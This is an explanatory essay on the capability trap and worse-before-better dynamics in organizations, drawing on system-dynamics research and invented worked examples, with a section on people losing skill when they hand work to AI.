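# Worse before better: the capability trap in organizations and in work delegated to AI

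## What it means for things to get worse before they get better

Some changes lower the performance of a machine, person or organization at first but bring a lasting improvement later. Researchers call this pattern worse-before-better. In the opposite pattern, better-before-worse, a quick gain is followed by a lasting loss. Maintenance, training and new working methods often follow the first pattern, and cutting them often follows the second, so people who judge by this month's figures may abandon useful changes and keep harmful ones. In the early 2000s, Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, management researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described how organizations run down their own abilities in this way and called the resulting state the capability trap.

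### A pump stopped for maintenance

To overhaul a worn pump before it fails, mechanics at a chemical plant have to stop it while it still works, so the plant loses output now to prevent breakdowns some months later. In the early 1990s, a team at the chemical company Du Pont built a simulation model of the firm's maintenance. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) reports that, in the model, performance had to deteriorate before it could improve, because working equipment had to come off line for planned maintenance while the old breakdowns and repair bills continued.

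Some invented figures make the shape plain. Suppose a pump ought to run 100 hours a week.

| Situation | Hours lost to planned stops | Hours lost to breakdowns | Hours running |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planned maintenance | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Maintenance begins, first weeks | 5 | 20 | 75 |
| Maintenance, a year on | 5 | 8 | 87 |
| Maintenance cancelled, first weeks | 0 | 8 | 92 |
| Maintenance cancelled, a year on | 0 | 20 | 80 |

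In the first three rows, things get worse before they get better, and in the last three they get better before they get worse. The best figure in the table, 92 hours, comes just after somebody cancels the maintenance, so a manager who looked only at weekly running hours would conclude that cancelling it was a good decision.

The dip is the period in which performance is lower than it would have been without the change. If breakdowns fall evenly from 20 hours to 8 over 48 weeks, the pump is back at 80 running hours in week 20, but it does not make up the hours it lost until about week 40. Performance without the change may differ from last month's figure. If the neglected pump had been on its way to losing 25 hours a week, its running time would soon have fallen to 75 hours anyway, so the change would not have caused much of the apparent dip. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened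 without the change, which is a large part of why such programs are hard to judge.

The breakdowns do not fall at once because the pump's condition is a stock, a quantity that accumulates over time. A flow is the rate at which something adds to a stock or drains it. Maintenance improves the pump's condition and wear degrades it, but the condition changes only gradually, however abruptly a manager changes these flows. Repenning and Sterman apply the same idea to capability, which is how much good output a process yields per hour worked. Skill is the part of capability that a person holds. Training, repairs and better procedures build capability, while worn machines, obsolete designs and staff turnover drain it. A workweek 20% longer might yield 20% more output, but only while the overtime lasts, whereas a gain in capability raises the yield of every later hour.

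People are surprisingly bad at reasoning about stocks. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, describes a test in which graduate students at an elite business school saw a graph of the water running into and out of a bathtub and had to draw the level in the tub. The task needs only arithmetic, but their average score was 46%. The level keeps rising as long as more water comes in than goes out, even while someone is turning the tap down. Similarly, a plant that cuts back its improvement work may see its equipment keep improving for a while, only more slowly. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, point out that this makes the first cuts seem almost risk-free.

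The delay between an action and its effect varies enormously with the kind of work. Schneiderman estimated in 1988 how long various processes took to halve their defects. Sterman reports the estimates as a few months for simple processes with short cycles, such as operator error in a job shop, and several years or more for product development. A patient boss can wait out a dip of a few months, but one that lasts several years will probably continue after the boss has left, and much else will have changed by the time it ends.

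A balancing loop is a chain of cause and effect that works to close the gap between a goal and the actual state. For example, when a pump fails and output drops below what customers have ordered, a manager sends mechanics to fix the pump, and output recovers. A reinforcing loop amplifies whatever change has begun, upward or downward. Mechanics who are busy with emergency repairs have no time for planned work, so more pumps fail and more mechanics go to emergencies. Operators who are behind on orders also become less willing to give up a working pump for an overhaul.

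Repenning and Sterman use this loop to explain how chemical plants declined after the 1973 oil crisis. Companies told their maintenance managers to save money. The managers had to repair critical equipment when it broke, so they could cut only preventive work, training and upgrades, and breakdowns rose. The same loop can also help a plant, because fewer breakdowns leave mechanics more time to prevent the next ones.

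In the capability trap, pressure for output crowds out investment in capability, so output falls and the pressure grows. This can happen without lazy workers or foolish managers, since each person may be doing what is sensible that day. It also happens outside companies. Repenning and Sterman give the examples of learning a new software package and starting an exercise program, which people put off because of the week's other demands.

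### Forrester's claim about short and long runs

The general idea is older than these factory studies. Jay Forrester, a professor of management at MIT, was the central figure in system dynamics, the computer modelling of stocks, flows and loops, which MIT researchers had been developing since 1956. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) listed three characteristics of social systems that mislead the people who try to repair them. First, most policies that people choose have little effect. Second, the few points where a push does have an effect are not where people expect them, and those who find one tend to push in the wrong direction. Third, the short-run and long-run consequences of a policy usually conflict. Forrester wrote that a policy that improves matters within five to ten years usually degrades the system beyond ten.

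His evidence came from companies and cities. He wrote that in troubled companies, he and his colleagues would ask the people at the key decision points what they were doing about the trouble, then combine the answers in a computer model. They often found that these policies were enough to cause the trouble. As it grew, the company did more of the same, believing the policies were the cure. The idea of the capability trap recognizably descends from this downward spiral.

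Forrester's urban work began in 1968, when John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, came to MIT. In the resulting model, cheap housing drew poor people into a city until they outnumbered the jobs. Incomes then fell, the pressure for cheap housing rose, and the new housing took up land that employers might have used. Forrester tested four common remedies: job programs, training for the lowest-income group, federal subsidies and low-cost housing. In the model, all four ranged from useless to harmful. The training result is a reason to question the assumption that investment in skills brings benefits if people are patient enough.

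Forrester built his models from statements about how each part of the system behaves, rather than estimating them statistically from historical records, and he granted that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it. His results about cities therefore follow from his assumptions about how a city works, and a reader who doubts those assumptions has no reason to accept the results.

He also wrote that policies with a short-run gain "usually" do long-run damage, but only that policies that bring long-run improvement "may" depress the system first. Thirty years later, Sterman likewise wrote only that policies with real leverage "often" cause worse-before-better behavior. Neither of them claims that an early loss is a sign of a later gain, and many changes make things worse without any later improvement.

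### Useful methods that most firms drop

Repenning and Sterman came to the subject by asking why few firms keep up management methods that work. In the 1980s American companies took up total quality management (TQM), a set of methods, many of them learned from Japanese firms, for finding and removing the causes of defects instead of repairing defective products one by one. TQM was out of fashion by the mid-1990s, even though studies had found that firms seriously committed to it did better than their competitors. Repenning and Sterman cite a 1998 report by Easton and Jarrell that fewer than 10% of the Fortune 1000, the thousand largest American companies by revenue, had well-developed TQM programs, and surveys by Rigby in which TQM fell from the third most used business tool in 1993 to the fourteenth in 1999. Researchers had also found that a range of personnel practices and product development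 methods worked, but few firms had kept them up.

Ignorance could not explain this, since American companies spent over $100 billion on consultants and training in 1997 and managers could easily find out what the best firms did. Repenning and Sterman attribute the difficulty to the workplace that adopts the method, though they concede that it would be easy to think TQM was a fad with little in it. A firm in trouble launches a program, people take time from production to carry it out, and output falls before the improvements arrive. Managers see the fall, decide that the method does not work, and try another, with the same result. Employees grow cynical about each new program.

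Meanwhile the firm rewards people who rescue late projects and stalled production lines, because everyone can see a rescue. The 2001 article takes its title from an engineer at a car company, who said, "Nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened."

The explanation fits the puzzle well, but the evidence for it in these two papers is narrow. The 2001 article draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. The 2002 paper rests on two initiatives inside one company, and Repenning and Sterman acknowledge that this limits how far anyone can generalize and that people recount past events with hindsight. A harder problem is that a good program in its dip and a bad program produce the same figures in the first months. The fact that managers gave up on a method early therefore doesn't show whether they threw away something valuable or were right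 to stop.

### The competence trap

The capability trap is easily confused with a related idea, the competency trap, which Levitt and March (1988) described in *Organizational Learning* and many later writers call the competence trap. An organization gets good results with an inferior procedure, so it uses that procedure more and becomes better at it. It never gains enough practice with a superior procedure to make it rewarding to use. In their software example, an office learns which system to use while becoming skilled in the one it already has, until a better system looks worse because nobody there knows it. They also cite the standard typewriter keyboard.

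Kim applies the idea to whole firms in *Why Successful Companies Fail*. Polaroid kept investing in instant film, became very good at making it, and filed for bankruptcy in 2001, after digital cameras arrived.

A firm in a competence trap keeps improving at the wrong thing, while a firm in a capability trap is losing its ability to do the right thing, or at least the thing it means to keep doing. To escape, Polaroid needed to start something new, whereas a plant with failing pumps needs to resume something it has let lapse. In both cases, the better course at first produces worse results than the current one.

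Denrell and Le Mens (2020) analysed a fully rational learner who looks ahead and explores as much as is optimal. They found that even this learner comes to prefer options that start well and decline with practice over options of equal expected value that start poorly and improve. The result is theoretical, and because the options are equally good on average, it establishes a bias but not how much harm the bias does. Still, it suggests that short-sightedness is not the whole problem.

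### Practice and work handed to AI

Writing about artificial intelligence in the last few years has described the same pattern. Delegation, which means handing a task or a share of one's tasks to an AI system, brings quick gains but can also lead to deskilling, the loss through lack of practice of unaided skill, or what a person can do without AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that immediate gains in efficiency may lead to a gradual loss of proficiency, and that the routine tasks on which junior staff learn their trade are the most likely to go to AI first. According to *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the problem, the danger lies less in delegation itself than in a feedback loop between short-run performance gains and shrinking opportunities to practise.

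People build skill through practice and lose it through forgetting, and delegating work to AI reduces their practice. An organization could even fall into both traps at once, getting better at using AI while its people lose the judgment to notice when the output is wrong. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar future organization and adds that the gap would stay hidden until a truly novel problem exposed it.

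The comparison with maintenance may not hold here. When a neglected pump fails, the failure shows in the plant's output. An analyst whose unaided skill has faded may still deliver good work for years if the AI system does that part of the job well, so the "worse" half of better-before-worse might never come.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes, as one remedy, that AI systems work alongside junior staff, supplying templates and outlines, and withdraw this help step by step as the staff become proficient. Work will presumably slow down when the help is withdrawn. If people have handed over their tasks and stopped practising, a remedy that restores the practice might look like a failure at first, and it is unclear what anyone could measure later to show that it was not.

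## How cutting time for learning raises output and then lowers it

A good program and a bad one can produce the same figures in their first months, so it helps to know what would make output recover. In their 2001 article, Repenning and Sterman explain this with a cause-and-effect diagram, adding one link at a time.

### The four loops

The diagram begins with a multiplication:

output = time spent working × capability

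Time spent on improvement raises capability only after people have found the cause of a problem, thought of a fix and tested it.

Senior managers set a goal for output, and the shortfall from that goal is the performance gap. Repenning and Sterman rarely found a process running above its goal, so there was almost always a gap. Most organizations are reluctant to hire staff or buy equipment, which leaves a manager two ways to close the gap.

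One way to close a performance gap is to press people to work more, which Repenning and Sterman call the Work Harder loop. People skip breaks and stay late, output rises, the gap shrinks, and the pressure eases. This is a balancing loop, and it acts quickly. More frequent and more detailed reviews by more senior people have the same effect as an order to work more.

The other is the Work Smarter loop. The manager presses for improvement, people train and experiment, capability rises, and the gap shrinks. This is also a balancing loop, but it is slow and may fail, because people don't always find the real cause of a defect and new tools don't always work. So when a production line serving an important customer stops, a sensible manager gets it running and orders overtime instead of sending the crew on a reliability course. Repenning and Sterman try to explain why the crew so seldom takes the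 course afterwards.

Repenning and Sterman explain that the two loops draw on the same hours. At first, people under pressure give up breaks, evenings and weekends. Once those are gone, they can find more time for production only by taking it from improvement. Capability then declines, and the wider performance gap leads them to take still more time from improvement. This Reinvestment loop, which eroded capability at the chemical plants, can also build it. In the successful programs Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often reserved the time freed by the first gains for further improvement. Elsewhere, companies responded to early results with layoffs or higher goals, and capability stalled or fell.

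Cutting time for improvement is tempting because output rises at first. An hour taken from improvement goes to production straight away, while capability takes time to fall. Repenning and Sterman call this the Shortcuts loop. Supervisors who put off maintenance get a "grace period" in which they gain both running time and money. A software engineer who skips the documentation to finish on time struggles weeks or months later, when she returns to fix the bugs. Each skipped hour therefore raises output at once through Shortcuts and lowers it later through Reinvestment.

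Repenning and Sterman ran the complete model twice from the same steady state. In the first run, people shifted effort from improvement to production. Output jumped, but capability gradually eroded until the loss outweighed the extra hours of production, and output ended below its starting level. In the second run, people shifted effort to improvement. Output dropped at once, then recovered and ended permanently higher. The article charts both runs without numbers on the axes and gives no equations for them, so readers can't tell how deep the dip is, how long it lasts, or how strongly improvement work must affect capability for output to recover.

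### Defects, and the problems that cause them

In the 2002 paper, Repenning and Sterman replace the single stock of capability with two stocks that people can count, at least in principle. The first is defects, work that people did wrongly and have not yet corrected. Even a sound product counts as a defect if it arrives late and the customer cares about the date. The second is process problems, the features of the machinery or the routine that produce defects, such as a dull cutting tool. Usable output is total new work, minus new defects, plus the old defects that people repair.

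A process problem keeps producing defects until somebody removes it. Suppose a dull tool spoils ten parts a day, and one mechanic can repair ten parts a day. If he repairs them all, the plant loses no parts, but he has no time for anything else. If he instead spends five days replacing the tool, usable output falls by ten parts a day and fifty spoiled parts pile up. He needs another five days to repair those. From the eleventh day he has nothing left to repair and can look for the next problem.

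The 2002 model therefore has a Rework loop, in which people close the gap by repairing defects. Like working harder, this helps quickly but has to continue indefinitely. The model also adds a second Reinvestment loop, because staff who are busy with repairs cannot remove the causes of the defects. The Shortcuts loop remains but is renamed Focus on Throughput.

Splitting the stock also shows when the Reinvestment loops change direction. Imagine a plant in which ten new process problems appear each month and the staff remove fourteen. If management cuts improvement work and removals fall to eleven, the plant is still getting better. If a second cut lowers removals to nine, problems begin to accumulate, defects rise, and the loops that had been helping the plant start to harm it. The second cut lowered removals by less than the first did, and nothing would have looked unusual on the day it took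 effect.

How far output falls at the start of an improvement effort depends on slack. If engineers can run their experiments while machines would otherwise be idle, output hardly falls. If every machine and person is already busy, each hour spent on improvement takes away an hour of production. Output therefore falls most in the plants under the most pressure, which are also the least able to tolerate the drop. Repenning and Sterman accordingly predict that the capability trap is more likely where people and machines have less slack, where investments take longer to produce results, and where many other things change during that delay. The last condition bears on how managers misread the signals.

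### A worker with forty hours

The following example is an invention and comes from neither paper, but it puts numbers on the two simulations. A worker has 40 hours a week, of which I go to improvement and the rest to production. Her capability, C, is the number of units she produces per hour of production, so her weekly output is

output = C × (40 − I)

Any given amount of improvement time supports a certain level of capability in the long run, and that level is 2.5√I. The square root means that each further hour helps less than the one before. Capability moves toward the supported level at a rate proportional to the distance remaining, with a time constant of 12 months:

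monthly change in C = (2.5√I − C) / 12

Under this rule, capability covers about 63% of the distance to its supported level in the first year and about 95% in three years. She starts with 4 hours of improvement a week, which supports a capability of 2.5 × 2 = 5. She is already at that level, so she produces 5 × 36 = 180 units a week.

She can now either raise her improvement time to 9 hours or cut it to 1. The supported capability is 7.5 with 9 hours and 2.5 with 1 hour, but on the first day her capability is 5 in either case and only the hours differ.

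| | 9 hours of improvement | 1 hour of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly output at once | 155 | 195 |
| After 1 month | 161 | 187 |
| After 3 months | 172 | 173 |
| After 12 months | 204 | 133 |
| In the end | 232.5 | 97.5 |
| Back at 180 after | about 4.7 months | about 2 months |
| Early loss repaid, or early gain used up | about month 10 | about month 4 |

With 9 hours of improvement she has 31 hours for production, so to return to 180 units a week she needs a capability of 180/31, or about 5.81. Her capability after t months is 7.5 − 2.5e^(−t/12), which reaches 5.81 at t = 4.7. By then she has lost about 237 units, or a week and a third of normal output, and she makes them up by about month 10.

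After one month, output is 187 with the cut in improvement time and 161 without it, so a manager comparing the two policies would conclude that the cut is much better. At a quarterly review the cut is still slightly ahead, but the order reverses shortly afterwards. Comparing total output since the change seems fairer, but it wrongly favors the cut for longer, until about six and a half months have passed.

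All these periods are proportional to the time constant. If capability responded in 3 months instead of 12, output would be back at 180 in about five weeks, and if it took 36 months, the dip would last 14 months. The first drop would still be 25 units, because it depends only on the hours. The size of an early loss therefore doesn't show how long it will last. Estimating that requires measuring how long capability takes to improve.

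Whether a change in improvement time raises output in the long run depends on how much capability changes. In the example, moving from 36 hours of production to 31 raises output in the end only if capability rises by more than 16%, because 36/31 is 1.16. Cutting improvement to 1 hour leaves 39 hours of production, which raises output permanently if capability falls by less than 8%. In the formula, capability falls by half. But if ordinary work kept her in practice and her capability settled at, say, 4.7, she would produce 183 units a week for good, and the manager who preferred the cut after a month would have been right.

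Spending more time on improvement is not always better, either. If she spent 30 hours on it, output would drop to 50 at once and recover only to 137, still below its original level.

### The tipping threshold

So far the worker keeps to her hours whatever happens to output. In a workplace that has a target, she would react to a shortfall. Suppose that she first takes whatever production time she needs to make 180 units, and improvement gets the rest:

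I = 40 − 180/C

At C = 5 she needs 36 hours to reach 180, which leaves 4 for improvement. Those 4 hours support a capability of 5, so nothing changes. If her capability slips to 4.9, she needs 36.7 hours, which leaves 3.3 for improvement, enough to support a capability of only about 4.5. Her capability therefore falls further, and next month she needs more hours still. If her capability had instead been 5.1, she would have had 4.7 hours for improvement, enough to support about 5.4, and it would have kept rising.

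A capability of 5 has become a tipping threshold, above which improvement reinforces itself and below which decline does. A very small push can make her cross it. Suppose her manager raises the target to 185 for one month and then returns it to 180.

| Month | Target | Hours left for improvement | Capability | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 180 | 4.0 | 5.00 | 180 |
| 0, target goes up | 185 | 3.0 | 5.00 | 185 |
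| 1, target goes back | 180 | 3.5 | 4.93 | 180 |
| 4 | 180 | 2.7 | 4.82 | 180 |
| 6.5 | 180 | 0 | 4.50 | 180 |
| 12 | 180 | 0 | 2.84 | 114 |

To meet the higher target, she at first gives up one hour of improvement time a week. After the target returns to its old level, she keeps meeting it for another five and a half months by using up the rest of her improvement time. Her output begins to fall only when she has none left. By then the successful month of 185 is long past, and someone looking for the cause of the decline would probably look at whatever happened in month six.

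The worker is so fragile because she starts exactly on the threshold. In *Past the Tipping Point*, Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001) model product development with the same kind of threshold, but their organization starts well above it. They had studied product development at American manufacturers for more than five years and wanted to explain why firms so often resort to firefighting, the unplanned shifting of staff to problems discovered late in a project.

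Their simulated organization launches one product a year. Its engineers must finish designing this year's product and do the groundwork for next year's, such as finding out what customers want and choosing the technology. When there are too few engineers, managers put them on the product closest to launch, and the groundwork suffers. Products that begin with poor groundwork have more faults in the design phase, so the next year the engineers have even less time for groundwork.

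If the organization completes 60% of the groundwork in one year, it completes about 75% the next year and nearly all of it the year after. If it completes 40%, it completes only about 25% the next year and eventually none. The threshold lies between 40% and 60%. Two otherwise identical organizations could therefore end up performing very differently just because one did more groundwork at the beginning.

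Repenning and colleagues then started the organization in the good state, with all the groundwork done, and gave it one year of extra work. With 20% more work, quality dropped for a time and then returned to its old level. With 25% more, the organization never recovered, even though the workload went back to normal. In both cases the organization did the extra work well during the overloaded year, so a manager would have concluded that people can always do a little more.

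The worker in the invented example behaves the same way once she has some margin. If she starts at a capability of 5.1 and the target rises to 185, her capability begins to fall but takes about 2.7 months to reach 5. She recovers if the higher target lasts two months, but not if it lasts three. At the end of the second month, she could not tell from her output that she had only weeks left in which she could still recover.

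A permanently higher target, by contrast, raises the threshold itself. At a target of 185 units, a worker improves only if her capability is above 5.18, so a worker at 5.1 who was improving under the old target gets worse under the new one. Repenning and colleagues found the same effect in their model. As managers put more projects into the plan, the threshold moves closer to the good state, and smaller and smaller shocks are enough to push the organization over it. They conclude that a company should keep some of its engineers unassigned, despite the instinct to keep everybody busy.

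People produce less while they learn a new tool, so introducing one acts like a temporary increase in workload. An organization with slack recovers from the dip and ends up better off, but the same tool can push an overloaded organization over its threshold and start a lasting decline. Repenning and colleagues therefore advise firms that are short of people not to invest in new tools and processes unless they cut the workload at the same time.

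In the invented example, the worker cannot move to 9 hours of improvement while she must make 180 units every week, because she would make only 155. But if her manager lowers the target to 155 for a month, her capability rises to about 5.2. When the target returns to 180, she meets it in fewer than 35 hours, has more than 5 hours left for improvement, and keeps improving without further help. Repenning and colleagues similarly report that postponing a project in trouble only adds to the next year's work, but that lengthening or skipping a model year reduces the load for long enough to stabilize the organization.

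The example soon becomes unrealistic above the threshold. With the target fixed at 180 units a week, the worker's capability climbs until it reaches 12.7. She then needs only 14 hours a week to meet the target and spends the other 26 on improvement. An employer would raise the target or cut staff, and each such step moves the threshold back up toward her capability. The upward spiral lasts only as long as the company leaves much of the freed time for improvement.

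### What a simulation can show

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a pattern. Three assumptions are enough for a brief overload to cause a lasting decline: improvement and production compete for the same hours, capability responds slowly, and people protect this week's target first. Such a decline therefore doesn't need an equally lasting cause.

The diagram alone does not establish that a decline will feed on itself. An arrow shows the direction of an effect but not its strength, and a reinforcing loop can be so weak that every disturbance dies out. In the invented example, a drop of 0.1 in capability lowers the level that her remaining hours can support by almost 0.5, so the decline feeds on itself. If the supported level fell by less than 0.1, she would drift back to where she started, even with the same four loops in place. Repenning and Sterman explain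 in a note to the 2002 paper that such diagrams do not specify the mathematics and that a formal model is often the next step in testing the theory.

Repenning's *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (2001) presents a formal model of firefighting and concludes that it can be self-reinforcing, and that organizations running several projects at once are far more susceptible to it than people had appreciated. This agrees with *Past the Tipping Point*, but the two papers come from the same research program and share its central assumption. Their agreement therefore shows that the result does not depend on one particular set of equations, without adding a second piece of evidence about companies.

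A simulation cannot show that real organizations meet its assumptions. The invented example assumes that people learn nothing from ordinary production, so capability falls toward zero when improvement time runs out. That is surely false of most work. If a worker learned even moderately on the job, her capability would stop falling well above zero. Whether she would still be worse off than before depends on the size of the effect, which someone would have to measure. The published 2002 model treats the output target as given from outside and leaves out hiring, because the managers whom Repenning and Sterman studied had no authority to expand capacity. It therefore omits a way out that is open to companies that can hire in a crisis.

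The threshold is also hard to locate exactly, as Repenning and colleagues concede. They offer symptoms instead: engineers who say there are too few people for the work, round-the-clock shifts, illness, low morale and high staff turnover. All of these occur in firms that are merely busy. The theory could therefore be used to explain almost any company's poor performance, because almost every company has had a busy year.

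A better test would look at the order of events. If the theory is right, time for improvement or groundwork should shrink first, while output holds up, and quality should keep falling after the workload returns to normal. A company that is only overloaded should recover when the extra work goes away.

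## When neglecting skills is a mistake and when it pays

Later studies using simulation models found that managers can overload their staff even when nobody is pressing them for output, and that a firm that neglects improvement can sometimes beat its more patient rivals. These findings cast doubt on the accounts described so far, in which organizations neglect improvement because somebody presses them for output, and would do better to resist.

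### The adaptation trap

Rahmandad and Repenning (2016), in *Capability erosion dynamics*, investigated why organizations lose abilities by studying two software groups whose abilities diverged despite similar settings and technology. In *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, an earlier conference paper on the study, Rahmandad calls the company Sigma and the products Alpha and Beta. Sigma had over 16,000 employees, and both products helped firms manage customer relationships. Beta's releases came out on time and worked well. After a promising start, Alpha ran into delays and quality problems.

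Software of this kind comes out in a series of releases, each of which adds features to the existing code. Testers can try only a fraction of the ways customers will use a release, so every release contains some bugs, which the developers have to fix while they write the next one. Each extra feature therefore takes developers' time twice, first to write it and later to fix the bugs customers report in it.

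Suppose a careful manager's team has 100 working days a month. Each feature takes 3 days to write and another 2 days to fix a year later, so the team can sustain 20 features a month, with 60 days of writing and 40 of fixing. It now produces 16. The manager doesn't know the limit, so she raises output by one feature each month and checks whether the team can cope.

| Month | New features | Days of writing | Days of fixing | Total days |
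|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 32 | 92 |
| 6 | 22 | 66 | 32 | 98 |
| 13 | 22 | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| 18 | 22 | 66 | 44 | 110 |

She stops at 22 because a 23rd feature would take more days than the team has. She passed the limit in month 5, although the team coped at every step. The extra bugs start arriving in month 13, and by month 18 the team needs 110 days a month. Even if she returns to 20 features in month 14, when the team first falls behind, it is still overloaded from month 17 to month 25 because it is fixing bugs in features it wrote a year earlier.

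Rahmandad and Repenning call this the adaptation trap. Managers sensibly look for the best workload by changing it a little and watching the result. But the benefit of each increase arrives before the harm, so every small increase looks right and they go past the best workload. Overloaded developers then trade quality for speed, which creates more bugs, and the team can tip into firefighting. The manager in the example would find the limit if she waited a year after each step, but that would take about four years, and by then the product and the staff would have changed.

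The evidence for the trap is weaker than the reasoning behind it. The researchers held 70 interviews during three months at Sigma and 20 more later. They chose Alpha and Beta because the two products had different results, then drew possible explanations from the interviews and built the model from the most prominent ones. The two products therefore can't also test the model. If the explanation is right, advice to resist pressure would not have helped Alpha's managers, who needed to consider the problems a feature would cause later when they agreed to write it.

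### When this year's sales pay for next year's skills

Rahmandad (2015), in *Connecting Strategy and System Dynamics*, recalls urging a software entrepreneur to build his web platform on a sound architecture and to invest in testing tools. The entrepreneur agreed that these things mattered, but said investors would judge him by his early results, which would decide whether he had any money to invest later. He also feared that a competitor would launch first.

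Earlier models kept the number of engineers or mechanics fixed regardless of sales. *Why myopic policies persist?*, a 2007 conference paper that Rahmandad developed into a journal article in 2012, removes that assumption in stages. Its simulated firm has two stocks, production ability and design ability. Production ability earns money directly, while design ability, such as skill at developing new products, only makes later investment in production more effective. Both wear away, with an average life of ten months. The firm invests $1 million a month and chooses what share, f, goes to design ability. It can also improvise, for instance by buying a start-up that already has a new product.

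With the budget fixed, Rahmandad's equations and parameters give the monthly profit on which the firm settles, in millions of dollars:

profit = 1.5 × (1 − f) × E − 3

E is the efficiency of investment in production. It equals 2.5 if the firm improvises and 1.2 × ln(100f) if it relies on its design ability, and the firm uses whichever is larger.

| Share spent on design ability | Long-run monthly profit |
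|---|---|
| 0% | $0.75 million |
| 8% | $0.45 million |
| 15% | $1.14 million |
| 24% | $1.35 million |
| 35% | $1.16 million |

The best share is 24%, so a firm that spends nothing is making a costly mistake. But a firm that spends 8% does permanently worse than one that spends nothing, because below about 10%, design ability is too weak to repay its cost. A cautious firm that raised its share from zero in small steps would see only losses, and waiting longer at each step would not help.

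Rahmandad also compared two firms that both move to 25%, one from 15% and the other from 35%. They start with almost equal profits and end with the same higher profit, but the firm that raises its share needs about 20 months to recover its starting profit, while the firm that cuts its share gains at once. Both moves are correct, but the managers who made the cut may well conclude that more cuts would also raise profits.

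In the next stage, the budget depends on sales. This creates a reinforcing loop in which sales pay for investment, investment builds ability, and ability brings in more sales. The best share falls from 24% to 9%, because the firm can reinvest money that comes back early. Suppose one use of $100 returns $11 every quarter and another returns $50 after a year. If the firm can't reinvest the earnings, the second use earns more over the year, $50 compared with $44. If it can reinvest each quarter's earnings on the same terms, the first earns almost $52.

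Accepting a dip in performance also stops being a good strategy. In Rahmandad's numerical experiments, any fall in performance cut the budget, which reduced ability and then performance again, and the firm never recovered. Under the strategies that succeeded, the firm always grew, only more slowly at first. The firm that spent nothing on design ability grew fastest for the first eight months, but a firm that spent 10% overtook it about two months later.

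Competition lowers the best share further. Rahmandad modeled several firms in a market of fixed size, where each firm's sales were proportional to what it could produce.

| Firms in the market | Share spent by the eventual winner |
|---|---|
| 101 firms, spending from 0% to 100% | 9% |
| Six firms, spending 0%, 3%, 6%, 9%, 12% and 15% | 3% |
| Two firms | whichever spends less |
| Firms that all choose with their rivals' choices in mind | 0% |

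In the crowd of 101, the firm at 9% can take customers from dozens of badly run rivals while it builds its design ability. Among six fairly efficient firms, it has few such rivals and loses customers to those that spend less. Every firm then wants to spend a little less than the others, and if they all reason this way, they end up spending nothing on design ability. Rahmandad found this outcome in many numerical examples, though he grants that his method is approximate. The managers in these simulations know that design ability would raise output, but they neglect it because they would lose too many customers before output rose.

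The result holds only under certain conditions. A firm's budget has to respond strongly and quickly to its sales, whereas many departments' budgets depend only loosely on their results. Growth has to keep bringing benefits as the firm gets larger. The market also has to be tight. When Rahmandad gave four firms a large market with room to grow, the one that spent 10% won, but in a market that was full from the start, the one that spent nothing won. He suggests building long-term abilities while a market is still forming, although young firms seldom have money to spare then. A cash reserve also helps, because it lets a firm keep investing when sales drop.

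Rahmandad's model also favors the neglectful firm by assuming that customers buy in proportion to what each firm can produce and don't leave over defects or late deliveries. In the factories that Repenning and Sterman studied, defects and late deliveries were among the main results of neglect. If customers leave an unreliable supplier quickly, short-term strategies should do worse than in the simulations.

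### Why disaster is only occasional

Companies often give up long-term investment, and most survive. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) cites a survey in which 78% of executives admitted to sacrificing some long-term value for smoother earnings. Writers have blamed such habits for disasters, including an explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City plant. But most large accounting studies link meeting earnings targets to better performance.

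To explain how both could be true, Rahmandad and colleagues built a model of a firm that divides a fixed number of working hours between earning revenue now and building capability. Managers move hours to revenue when it falls short of what investors expect, and back to capability when it falls short of its best level. A number from 0 to 2 sets how much weight they give to revenue. At 1, the two responses cancel out when capability slips, and managers keep the best long-run division of hours. Below 1, they give capability extra hours until it recovers. Above 1, they take hours away from capability when it is low, which creates a tipping threshold.

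A firm at 1.5 recovers from a slump that cuts its revenue by 25% but never recovers from one of 30%. A firm that doesn't cross the threshold, though, loses almost no revenue by shifting hours. Rahmandad and colleagues gave the same series of ups and downs in demand to a firm at 1.8 and a firm at 0.2. Both earned almost the same total, and the revenue-focused firm had much steadier income, which investors like. A second series had the same average and variability but contained long slumps, from month 5 to month 20 and from month 40 to month 70. The revenue-focused firm did better for more than a year of the first slump, but its capability kept falling until it dropped below the threshold and revenue collapsed.

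The researchers then ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of management style and variability of demand. No firm with a management style of 1 or below failed. Where demand varied a lot and management style was above roughly 1.5, most firms failed. Among the survivors, those most focused on revenue had the steadiest income, and a disproportionate number of them happened to have had long stretches of good demand. Anyone who compares only surviving companies will therefore find that protecting earnings goes with good results. This weakens the accounting studies as evidence that neglect is harmless, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

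Managers have the same difficulty learning from their own record. One who cuts travel and training in her first slump meets her target and earns praise, so in the next slump she cuts maintenance as well. Each success brings her closer to a threshold she cannot see. How much she can safely cut depends partly on what the firm spends on capability in ordinary years. In the model, a firm that spends more than the best amount can withstand larger shocks but earns less. A firm that spends far too little loses its stable position and declines even without a shock.

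The firms at 1 or below are safe only because their number of hours is fixed. In a slump, such a firm lets its revenue drop, keeps all its staff and goes on investing. In Rahmandad's model of competition, the drop in revenue would shrink its budget, and the firm might go under. A manager whose company lives on its current sales therefore risks running out of money if she keeps investing in capability through a slump, as well as running down capability if she protects revenue instead.

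### Cost, delay and wear

Whether an investment in capability succeeds also depends on the investment itself. Suppose a maintenance crew spends 100 hours a month on fixes meant to last, and each hour saves 0.1 hours of repair work a month for as long as the fix lasts. The outcome depends on how long a fix takes to start working and how soon it wears out.

| Delay before a fix works | How long it lasts | Hours lost made up by new savings | Lasting change in free hours per month |
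|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 36 months | from month 13 | +260 |
| 12 months | 36 months | from month 22 | +260 |
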